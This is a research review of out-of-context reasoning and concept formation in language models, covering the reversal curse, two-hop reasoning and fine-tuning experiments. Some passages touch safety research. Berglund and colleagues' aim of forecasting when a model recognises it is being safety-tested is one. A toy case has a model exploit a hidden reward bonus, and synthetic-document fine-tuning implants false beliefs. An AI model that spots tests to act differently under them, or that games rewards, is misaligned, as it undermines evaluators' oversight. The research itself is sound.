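# Out-of-context reasoning and novel concept formation in language models, and whether general intelligence needs them

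## What the two abilities are and what is claimed about them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Some researchers believe the models still draw too few conclusions from this text and invent no concepts of their own. They think these two failings separate language models from general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

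The ability to draw conclusions from knowledge in memory is called out-of-context reasoning (OOCR), while novel concept formation has no agreed definition. Claims that models lack these abilities vary in strength. They can mean that models lack the ability entirely, that they use it too unreliably to matter, or that they succeed only when they can write out their steps. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems with so much knowledge in memory had connected so little of it, which fits either of the first two claims. One clean experimental success would refute only the first claim.

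### What a model stores and what it sees

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the model estimates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; Ω), the probability of the next token wₜ given the previous tokens and the weights Ω.

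*Pretraining* sets the model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them, over an enormous body of text, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of texts, usually to teach a task or a style of answering. Experimenters like fine-tuning because they can add a few invented facts to a trained model and know exactly which sentences about those facts it was trained on.

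The *context window* is the text available to the model while it answers, which consists of the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. A training document is not in the context window unless someone pastes it in. Otherwise, only its effect on the weights remains. A *forward pass* is one run through the network's layers, in order, from input to next token. Any reasoning that the model does not write down before that token has to happen within that pass. *Chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each written step joins the context window, where later passes can use it. Many current products hide this reasoning from the user, but it still counts as written because it is in the context window.

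A language model can use new information in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*, or it can store the information in its weights through training. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the two by how many bits each saves the model when it predicts unseen queries. In-context learning is like an open-book exam, while most tests of OOCR are like closed-book exams without scratch paper, because the model cannot write out its reasoning before it answers.

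### Out-of-context reasoning

The current definition comes from *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026) by Owain Evans, a researcher at Truthful AI and UC Berkeley. Under this definition, a model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and none of that reasoning appears in the context window. Evans gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model draws both facts it needs from its weights, whether or not it thinks aloud. When allowed to think aloud, it reasons in context by writing that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, then answers Cela. If the user demands an immediate answer and the model gives Cela's name with nothing before it, the answer is a case of OOCR, because the model must have combined the two facts without writing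 out the steps.

The Nobel question shows the *deductive* form, in which the model chains facts and the answer must be true if the facts are. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that if a stands in relation r₁ to b, and b stands in relation r₂ to c, then the question (a, r₁, r₂) has the answer c. Here a is Taylor Swift, r₁ is "born in the year", b is 1989, r₂ is "literature prize of that year went to", and c is Cela. Researchers call this a *two-hop question* and call b the *bridge entity*. The question doesn't name the bridge, so the model has to find it before it can look up the second fact.

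In the *inductive* form, the model infers a rule or a hidden quantity from many separate training examples, which do not logically guarantee that the inference is correct. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on sentences that gave the distances between a place labelled only "City 50337" and various known cities. Only taken together do the sentences indicate that the place is Paris. The researchers then asked the models which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, without including any of the distances in the prompt.

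Their formal definition explicitly separates training from testing. Let z be a hidden fact, such as the identity of the city. One process, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions that also depend on z but look quite different from the documents. A model that answers the questions well, with no training documents in its prompt, must have learned z in training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds an abductive variety, in which the model uses facts from earlier training to infer a hypothesis that would explain patterns in its data. For example, it might infer whether a source is reliable.

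In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) distinguished two ways a model might reach a conclusion without writing out the reasoning. The model may retrieve the premises from memory one after another and combine them within the forward pass. Or training may already have combined them, so that the model only has to retrieve the conclusion. For a chain of a hundred premises, Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve them all in sequence before answering, whereas training could in principle have combined them beforehand.

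He also proposed looking for the consolidated conclusion by comparing two models, one trained on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and the other on only the first two statements. If the second model has deduced that A implies C, its behaviour and internal representations on that point should resemble those of the first model, which was trained on it directly.

For the inductive form, some indirect evidence suggests that the inference happens during training. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, without letting it reason in writing. It did worse on all five tasks than versions fine-tuned on such documents. They argue that a model that cannot find the hidden value with the documents in front of it is unlikely to find it from memory in one forward pass, so the fine-tuned model had probably found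 it already during training. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant examples. More examples in the prompt might not have closed the gap, though, since going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped.

Showing that the model reasoned at all is harder. A web page on the events of 1989 may mention both Cela's prize and Swift's birth, and a model that learned the pairing from such a page would have taken a *shortcut*, reaching the right answer without the reasoning being tested. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot rule this out, and says they look for questions whose answers a model has very probably not memorised.

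The stricter remedy is to use *synthetic facts*, which are invented so that no model can have seen them before. Treutlein and colleagues used random numbers as city names and added noise to the distances so that they would not match any the model had memorized in pretraining. A model asked to define an unknown function may be right only because it tends to answer x + 14, so they also measured how often it gave that answer for a different function. However, a fact learned in brief fine-tuning may be stored in the weights quite differently from one that recurs throughout pretraining. If so, failure on the invented fact is weaker evidence about the familiar one.

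Evans said in 2023 that if OOCR is weak and stays weak as models grow, models can know only what people put into the training text and what the models derive in writing. Developers could train later models on that written reasoning, but he thought the limitation would still be significant. Fu and colleagues likewise assume that an intelligent model should ideally store single facts and combine them when needed, without writing out the steps. The claim that general intelligence *requires* this ability is stronger, and it is open to doubt because people use pencil and paper to solve long problems.

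### How the term arose and how its meaning spread

*Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, a 2023 workshop abstract, introduced the expression "out-of-context", and Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) explained the choice in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained models on definitions that tied a meaningless string to a famous person, and separately on questions about the string. The definitions never appeared in the same context as the questions, yet they influenced the answers. The name was meant to highlight this and to distinguish the phenomenon from in-context learning.

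Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrowed the term, with credit, and applied it to reasoning instead of learning. They wanted to forecast when a model might recognise that it is undergoing a safety test, using only what it had learned about such tests in training. They say a model does "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if a training document influences its output on a prompt, and the connection between the document and the prompt is one that only a sophisticated understanding of both would reveal.

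Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company, Latent AI, whose chatbot Pangolin always answers in German. A model's German reply counts as sophisticated out-of-context reasoning if the prompt mentions only Latent AI and the model has to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. Replying in German because the prompt says to, or by reciting a training example that matches the prompt exactly, does not count. The definition's main weakness is the word "sophisticated", which they admit they do not define rigorously. They also grant that nearly all reasoning by language models fits the description to some degree.

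The 2026 definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the reasoning appears in the text, but it also covers new cases. In his 2023 talk, Evans required both that the premises come from training and that the model write no steps. When an audience member asked why he combined these conditions, he agreed that they could be studied separately. The 2026 primer counts a calculation such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) as OOCR when a model does it without intermediate steps, even though every number is in the prompt. Such calculations show how much reasoning a model can do in a forward pass, but not whether it draws conclusions from its training data. The experiments relevant to that complaint are those that meet both of the 2023 conditions.

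Other papers define OOCR differently. Fu and colleagues count any case in which key information is missing from the context and the model learned it in training, so simply recalling a fact qualifies. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes false conclusions. A model that has learned that people who live in Paris speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris, may conclude that Raul speaks French. If the training data happen to pair living in Paris with programming in Java, it may conclude in the same way that Raul codes in Java. The paper counts both the sound inference and the spurious one as OOCR, and attributes them to the same tendency to form associations.

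*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" in its widest sense. It applies the term to the recall of specific facts, to models that call their own code insecure after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to a model that acts as if it were living in the nineteenth century after learning to give that century's bird names.

These differences matter because the claim "language models lack OOCR" is plainly false if recall counts, but an open empirical question if the model has to chain facts or find a hidden rule. Success under Huang and colleagues' definition also doesn't show that a model reasons well.

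### Novel concept formation

A concept, for working purposes, is a way of grouping or describing things that lets its owner say or predict something without going through the cases one by one. Novel concept formation is arriving at a useful concept that neither the training text nor the prompt supplied, and then reasoning with it. Much of the disagreement about whether models can do this comes from running together four different achievements:

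1. *Using a concept that the prompt defines.* A prompt states that a "glorp" is an even number whose digits add up to a prime, and asks whether 34 is one. (It is.) The word is new, but the user did the inventing.
2. *Inducing a concept that people already have.* A model sees 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 marked "yes" and 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 marked "no", and works out that the "yes" numbers are primes. The model has to find the concept, though pretraining will have described it thousands of times.
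3. *Combining known concepts to useful effect.* Suitcases and wheels were both familiar long before anybody sold many suitcases on wheels.
4. *Forming a concept that nobody supplied.* In the nineteenth century the physicist Rudolf Clausius found that, around any reversible cycle, the heat exchanged divided by the temperature sums to zero. It followed that bodies have a further property, which physics had no word for. He called it entropy, and a good deal of later physics depends on it.

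This ordering is the report's own and does not follow a published taxonomy. Only the entropy case is novel concept formation in the full sense. The boundary between forming a new concept and combining existing ones is not sharp, since Clausius built entropy out of heat and temperature, and almost any new concept will look like a combination to someone who already knows the parts. Anyone designing a test of concept formation therefore has to specify where they draw the line.

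Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave the best-known classification of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. *Exploratory* creativity finds possibilities that the rules of an established style of thought allow but nobody had tried, such as a new piece in an old musical form. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things the old style excluded. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and got new geometries.

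Boden's scheme and the fourfold list overlap only partly. The wheeled suitcase is combinational in Boden's sense, and entropy is closer to transformational. But a new concept need not overturn anything, and many useful ones arise when someone exploring an existing theory notices that one quantity keeps recurring. Boden's scheme classifies ideas by how they are produced, while the fourfold list classifies concepts by who supplied them. Claims about language models usually depend on who supplied the concept.

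Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who discovers prime numbers unaided has been creative, even though the ancient Greeks already knew about them. For a language model, the two kinds of novelty are nearly the same, because pretraining covers so much of human writing that it probably includes any concept already in circulation. Experimenters can either look for ideas that are new in history, which are rare and hard to judge, or invent a small world with its own hidden regularities and test what concepts the model forms from it.

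### Where the two abilities meet

A model can use either ability without the other. Answering the Nobel question requires OOCR but no new concept. A model that reached a new and useful concept through pages of written reasoning would have formed it in context, without OOCR in the sense relevant here. Inductive OOCR involves both abilities when the thing to be inferred has no name.

Treutlein and colleagues recognized that even an uninformative name like City 50337 might help the model, by giving it something to attach its conclusion to and hinting at what sort of thing there is to find. So they designed a task without a name, *Mixture of Functions*. In each run they chose two functions from a list of five, for example x − 1 and 3x. Every training document contained three input-output pairs, all from one of the two functions, and nothing in it named a function or mentioned that there were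 two. After fine-tuning, they asked the model to pick the set of functions behind the data from a multiple-choice list. GPT-3.5 did poorly in absolute terms but better than the baseline, and it also had some ability to report how many functions there were.

This is OOCR on any of the definitions, since the evidence was in the training data and the model wrote out no reasoning steps. It is also a simple version of what Clausius did, in that the model had to represent some unlabelled structure because the data made more sense with it. The resemblance is limited, because subtracting one and multiplying by three are schoolroom operations, the possible answers were given in a list, and the idea of data that come from two sources is an old one in statistics. The result is therefore a case of inducing a concept that people already have. A much better test would use a hidden variable that pretraining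 had given the model no ready way to describe. Experimenters would have to look for it in the model's predictions, because there would be no existing word for the model to report.

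## What a model can do with a single fact learned in training

In the simplest tests of OOCR, experimenters train a model on a single fact in one form, then ask a question that requires it in another form, with no hints in the prompt. The outcome depends heavily on how the form changes. A model that learns "Pangolin answers in German" can sometimes go on to answer in German, but training on "A is B" may not make a model any better at producing A when given B.

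Most of the classic experiments date from 2023. Evans notes in his primer that they used weaker models than today's and recommends them mainly for their designs and concepts. Their scores are outdated, but researchers still build on their methods.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin. Aardvark replied to the name of a country with its international calling code, Raccoon gave the antonym of an adjective, and Albatross answered every question wrongly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of all seven. The test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question for it, but no description of how it behaves. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' replies, so the model had to work out how to reply from the descriptions.

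After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description, GPT-3 averaged 6% accuracy at best, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their automatic scoring. When they had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots without rewording the descriptions did not raise accuracy above its level before training.

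Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest why rewording matters so much. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. When the training text gave each biography in a single wording, the models later correctly answered only 9.7% of direct questions about people left out of their question-answering practice. With five rewordings of each biography and the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96%. On their account, varied wording ties each attribute more closely to the person's name. A model trained on only one wording may memorise the words without storing the fact in a form it can use. This gives some support to the worry that a model's failure to use a synthetic fact is weak evidence about how it uses familiar ones.

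Accuracy on the chatbot test also rose with model size for both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, a model family from Meta. Part of that rise does not reflect OOCR, because the smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues therefore measured recall separately and found that even the smallest models learned to recite a chatbot's description in reply to an unfamiliar question, but they were worse than larger models at acting on it. When the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, so that the model had to chain two facts, the best score was 9%.

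Seventeen per cent is not much, but a weak tendency can grow if further training rewards it. The researchers showed this with a toy case. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, leaving Pangolin out for a control group, and then trained the models by trial and error to earn a reward. The prompt asked Pangolin, in English, for a film review. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y),

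where the first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and the second is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt hinted at the bonus for German. After 500 updates, the models that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2. The control models never found the bonus and levelled off just below 1.

### Reliable sources and negated statements

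Real training text contains contradictions, so it matters which statements a model absorbs. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on text from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each of 60 chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions showing which source was right, and the researchers controlled how often that was TechNews. They then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had always been right, 92% when it had been right in three cases out of four, and 60% when the two sources had been equally reliable. This test only required the model to recall what a chatbot did. An attempt to make it act on the more reliable source's description was inconclusive.

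Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's track record also changes how much the model later learns from it. The paper is the later version of their work on definitions of meaningless strings. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a famous name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random six-character string, so the model had learned no meaning for it in pretraining.

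In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the text. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with a second tag contradicted the answers. For example, abc might be defined as Socrates, while every answer about abc was false of Socrates. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same two tags, but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the first, reliable tag.

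Nothing in the second stage trained the model to make this distinction, and it predicted both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from the second stage's text. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. It could also cause errors, because when definitions with the reliable tag were right for 95% of aliases, the model tended to follow them even for the aliases where the question-and-answer pairs contradicted them.

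The researchers also used a simple classifier to look for the tag in the model's internal activity while it answered, but the classifier could not detect it. The model was therefore probably not checking the source of each definition as it answered, which fits the view that at least some out-of-context inference happens during training.

An unreliable tag works a little like the word "not", and the models seem to handle negation poorly. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false pairings even though they hurt its predictions. In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the two tags with "is" and "is not". When asked for the name behind an alias, the model was more likely to give the one it had seen after "is". On questions about attributes, such as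 the country where the person lived, "is" had no such advantage.

The training objective is a likely reason. After "qwe is not", the next token to predict is still "Curie", so the update strengthens the link between qwe and Curie just as it would without the "not". The model has to learn separately how negation changes that link. However, this was a side experiment on a small model, and larger models may well handle negation better.

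### The reversal curse

During the chatbot work, the researchers noticed that a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce Smith's name when they prompted it with the office and the year. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *The Reversal Curse*.

The researchers used GPT-4 to invent people and a description for each, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of 30 people, every training sentence put the name first. For a second group of 30, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts hold in either direction. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 and asked it about the first two groups in both directions.

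When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the people whose descriptions had come first. It gave the right description, which is harder to match word for word, for 50.0% of those whose names had come first. When the question reversed that order, the scores for the two groups were 0.1% and 0.0% respectively.

A model that scored zero could still have learned something, since the right name might have become more likely without becoming the most likely. So the researchers compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability, so the right name was, if anything, slightly less likely. Across twelve runs on four sizes of model, no statistical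 test showed a significant difference. A larger dataset and different training settings did not help either.

A model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but fails to make this inference when it has only learned "A is B" in training. This failure, called the reversal curse, is one of the clearest failures of out-of-context reasoning on record, because the model can do the logic involved.

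A fair test of reversal needs a converse that follows from the trained fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the trained fact as A R B and the test as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R.

The inverse of "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" is "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith". Swapping the two sides of a statement is not always valid, since "Rex is a dog" does not mean that every dog is Rex. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit only one person, so swapping is valid in their test.

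The researchers also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. Then they asked the reverse question, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is (Tom Cruise). GPT-4 named the child for 33% of the pairs, even though it had ten attempts at each and one correct answer counted as success. Because the second test covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, the comparison on those pairs is 100% against 33%, not 79% against 33%.

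This test is less controlled than the one with invented people, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have tuned GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals. But the LLaMA-1 models, which had no such tuning, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger gap with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

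Grosse and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 with a third method, influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example changes a model's output. Examples that stated a fact in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than examples that stated it in the reverse order. Evans credits Grosse and colleagues with discovering the curse independently.

None of these scores comes from a frontier model of 2025 or 2026. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 still failed such questions in May 2024, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) treats the failure as a flaw that current models still have. Asking a 2026 model about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would show little, because the example is now famous and many texts about it name the mother before the son. A proper retest would require training the newest models on newly invented facts.

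### Why training works in one direction

The usual explanation starts from the training objective. For the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", the next-token objective includes P(title | name) but not P(name | title), because the name comes first and the model never has to predict it from the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may alter the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film. Altering the film's representation too would be sensible, but the training objective for this sentence doesn't reward it.

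*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions. In its model, one block of a weight matrix holds the forward relation and another block holds the reverse relation r₋. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero. Let h([b, r₋], a) be the margin by which the model scores the right answer to a reversed question about b above a wrong answer a. The theorem gives

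h([b, r₋], a) = 0 for every wrong answer a.

The right name is level with all the others, which is just what the comparison with random names found.

If this account is correct, a different training objective should weaken the curse, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several objectives that hide words and train the model to restore them. Reversal worked only when the model had to predict the first-named entity during training. Even then, the model's internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than a single two-way record of the fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024)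 rewrote the training text, but this also supplies the missing direction instead of getting the model to infer it.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* conjectures that the curse has a deeper cause, which is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent the same concept inconsistently and let different concepts become entangled. If a model represents Mary Stone differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is the subject of one, a fact attached to the first representation will not carry over to the second. This is compatible with the explanation based on the training objective, since training in one direction does little to make the model unify the two representations.

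The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) argues that the curse concerns how models look up knowledge, not whether they can reason. Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, which supports this view. But the complaint about OOCR is that models make poor use of what they have stored, and the argument doesn't answer that.

Some evidence also suggests that the failure is only partial. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports tests in which researchers added new tokens to models and trained only those tokens' vectors, on statements such as a < b. The models mostly beat chance on tests of symmetry and other basic properties of relations, though not consistently. This may be because everything a model learned about a new token had to go into that token's vector, where it was available whichever side of the relation the token was on.

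People also tend to recall things better in one direction. Almost everyone recites the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies that find backward recall harder in general. A famous name is also a better cue than an obscure one, so someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother might not recall who she is on hearing her name alone. The comparison with people explains part of the celebrity result, but much less of the result for invented people. Someone who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film may be slow to name its director, but would surely do better than pick a name at random. Berglund and colleagues know of no human ordering effect as strong as the one they found in models. People can also practise recalling a fact in both directions while they learn it, whereas standard next-token training includes no such step.

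### Operations on a stored fact

Reversal is one of four operations that Allen-Zhu and Li tested on their invented biographies. The main dataset described 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. In a typical entry, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The researchers trained the models on every biography but gave them practice questions about at most half of the people. They then asked the same kinds of question about the other half, so the models could not rely on memorised answers.

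*Retrieval* meant recalling an attribute or part of one. With enough rewording in the training text, the models were nearly perfect at recalling whole attributes but had more trouble with parts. A model that could give Anya's full date of birth might fail to give the year alone, apparently because the year came last in the training text and the model needed to produce the month and day first. Similarly, if the biographies always named the employer before the city where the person worked, the model could answer in that order but did far worse when it had to name the city first.

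*Classification* and *comparison* required one small step beyond retrieval, such as saying whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. For some questions, the researchers arbitrarily gave each of 100 majors a "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first wrote down the relevant fact, for example "October". The scores below come from models that practised the tasks on 50,000 people.

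| Question | Baseline | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's luckiness score, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

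The last column shows that the models had the facts and could learn the luckiness scores, but they could hardly use them without the written step. Training with written steps did not help much once the researchers removed those steps. Models trained this way scored 55.0% on the comparison of majors. Larger models trained on far more people still barely beat chance on that comparison.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently manipulate stored knowledge without writing it out. The models did learn one simple task, telling even months from odd ones, though inefficiently. They reached 95.3% accuracy, but they needed 10,000 practice examples to get to about 76%, even though there are only twelve months to sort into two classes. The arithmetic was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 could tell, without writing the sum, whether two small numbers in its prompt added up to an even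 number.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real people. It could give the birth dates of the celebrities in the test 99% of the time. But when it had to answer immediately which of two was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, close to chance. GPT-4 no longer had this problem when it wrote the dates down first.

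In *inverse search*, the models had to identify a person from their attributes. They scored close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Neither more rewording nor a larger model helped. Scores improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, which meant the search was no longer inverse.

Writing out steps helps a model with inverse search only if the text has labels to search by. Asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. This works because Bible text on the web has verse numbers both before and after the verses. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* are not numbered, so the same method is not available for the novel.

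### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model that answers questions about a new fact may only be repeating what it read. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They proposed three criteria for how deeply a model believes a fact: it uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

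Their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, begins with a long description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. For each fact, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

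Researchers trained one model on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Across the 24 facts they tested, the models generally answered in line with what they had learned, except on the most absurd claims.

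This goes well beyond repeating a sentence, but it is weaker evidence of OOCR than it first appears, because the models could reason in writing. The descriptions of the imagined worlds also included some implications of each fact, so the documents may have stated part of what the models were tested on. The models clearly did recall a relevant fact without a cue, which a person would also have to do before reasoning with it.

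The beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling a model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should rely on common sense, lowered its belief only slightly. Most beliefs survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically made almost no difference. By contrast, a model that had only read the false fact in its prompt often stopped believing it.

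*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between prompting and training on documents, fine-tuning a model to treat whatever is in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in longer arguments the model gave up the belief more easily than one trained in through documents. Storing a fact in the weights therefore helps a model hold on to it, even though the context window is much better for reversing or comparing facts.

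Models adopted implausible facts less consistently. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had retained both the old law and the new one, and the form of the question determined which it used.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar division inside the models. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted falsehoods as true. In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods found most of them, but missed every invented event from after the model's training data ended and three of the five topics in the next most plausible group. Detecting a falsehood this way does not prove that the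 model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that.

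## Combining two facts that were learned separately

Models often know both facts behind a two-hop question and still get it wrong when they can't write out the steps. Ofir Press and colleagues called this the *compositionality gap*. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap as considerable in many models and no smaller in larger ones. Scores on later tests have ranged from zero to more than 80%, depending mostly on how the model learned the two facts.

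### One question through the network

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), requires combining the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, because he links the two facts. The two positions that matter most are the last token of "Imagine", where the model has processed enough of the prompt to identify Lennon, and the last token of the whole prompt, where it has to produce Ono's name.

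The model processes the prompt in a stack of layers, each adding to what the layers below it computed. In the simplest account, lower layers retrieve the song's performer, Lennon, at the position of "Imagine" in the prompt. Attention, which moves information between positions, then carries this result to the end of the prompt, where the remaining layers retrieve Lennon's spouse.

The second lookup can come too late because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that stores the fact about the performer in its 20th layer and the fact about Lennon's spouse in its 10th. By the time the model has identified Lennon, it has passed the layer that could have supplied Ono. The same model answers correctly when asked directly who Lennon's spouse is, because his name reaches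 the 10th layer in time. The name would also reach that layer in time if the model wrote down "John Lennon" first.

According to Balesni and colleagues, *Hopping Too Late* found that models often identify the bridge entity but don't use it in later layers. This fits the account, but the order in which facts are stored across layers can't explain every failure. If a model's facts were spread evenly over its layers, two of them would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if the model stored some facts in several places. A model whose only problem was this order should therefore answer at least half of all two-hop questions correctly. Scores far below that need another explanation.

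Larger models may not follow this sequence of lookups either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for each entity inside Llama 3 and an older model, GPT-J, on questions the models had answered correctly. It used Patchscopes, a method that copies the model's internal state at some layer into a different prompt and checks which entity the model then names. For two-hop questions, the results for Llama 3 roughly fit the sequence. The bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question around layer 5, on average, and the answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 10.

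For three-hop questions, the answer was readable at the end of the prompt around layer 5, long before either of the two bridge entities, which appeared around layers 18 and 15. This does not fit a model that works through the hops in order, which should reach the answer last. The model may have had a shortcut from the subject to the answer, since these were facts from ordinary training. The bridge entities may also have been present earlier in a form that Patchscopes could not read.

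### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They generated 693 sets of three names, with the names in each set related in the same way. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

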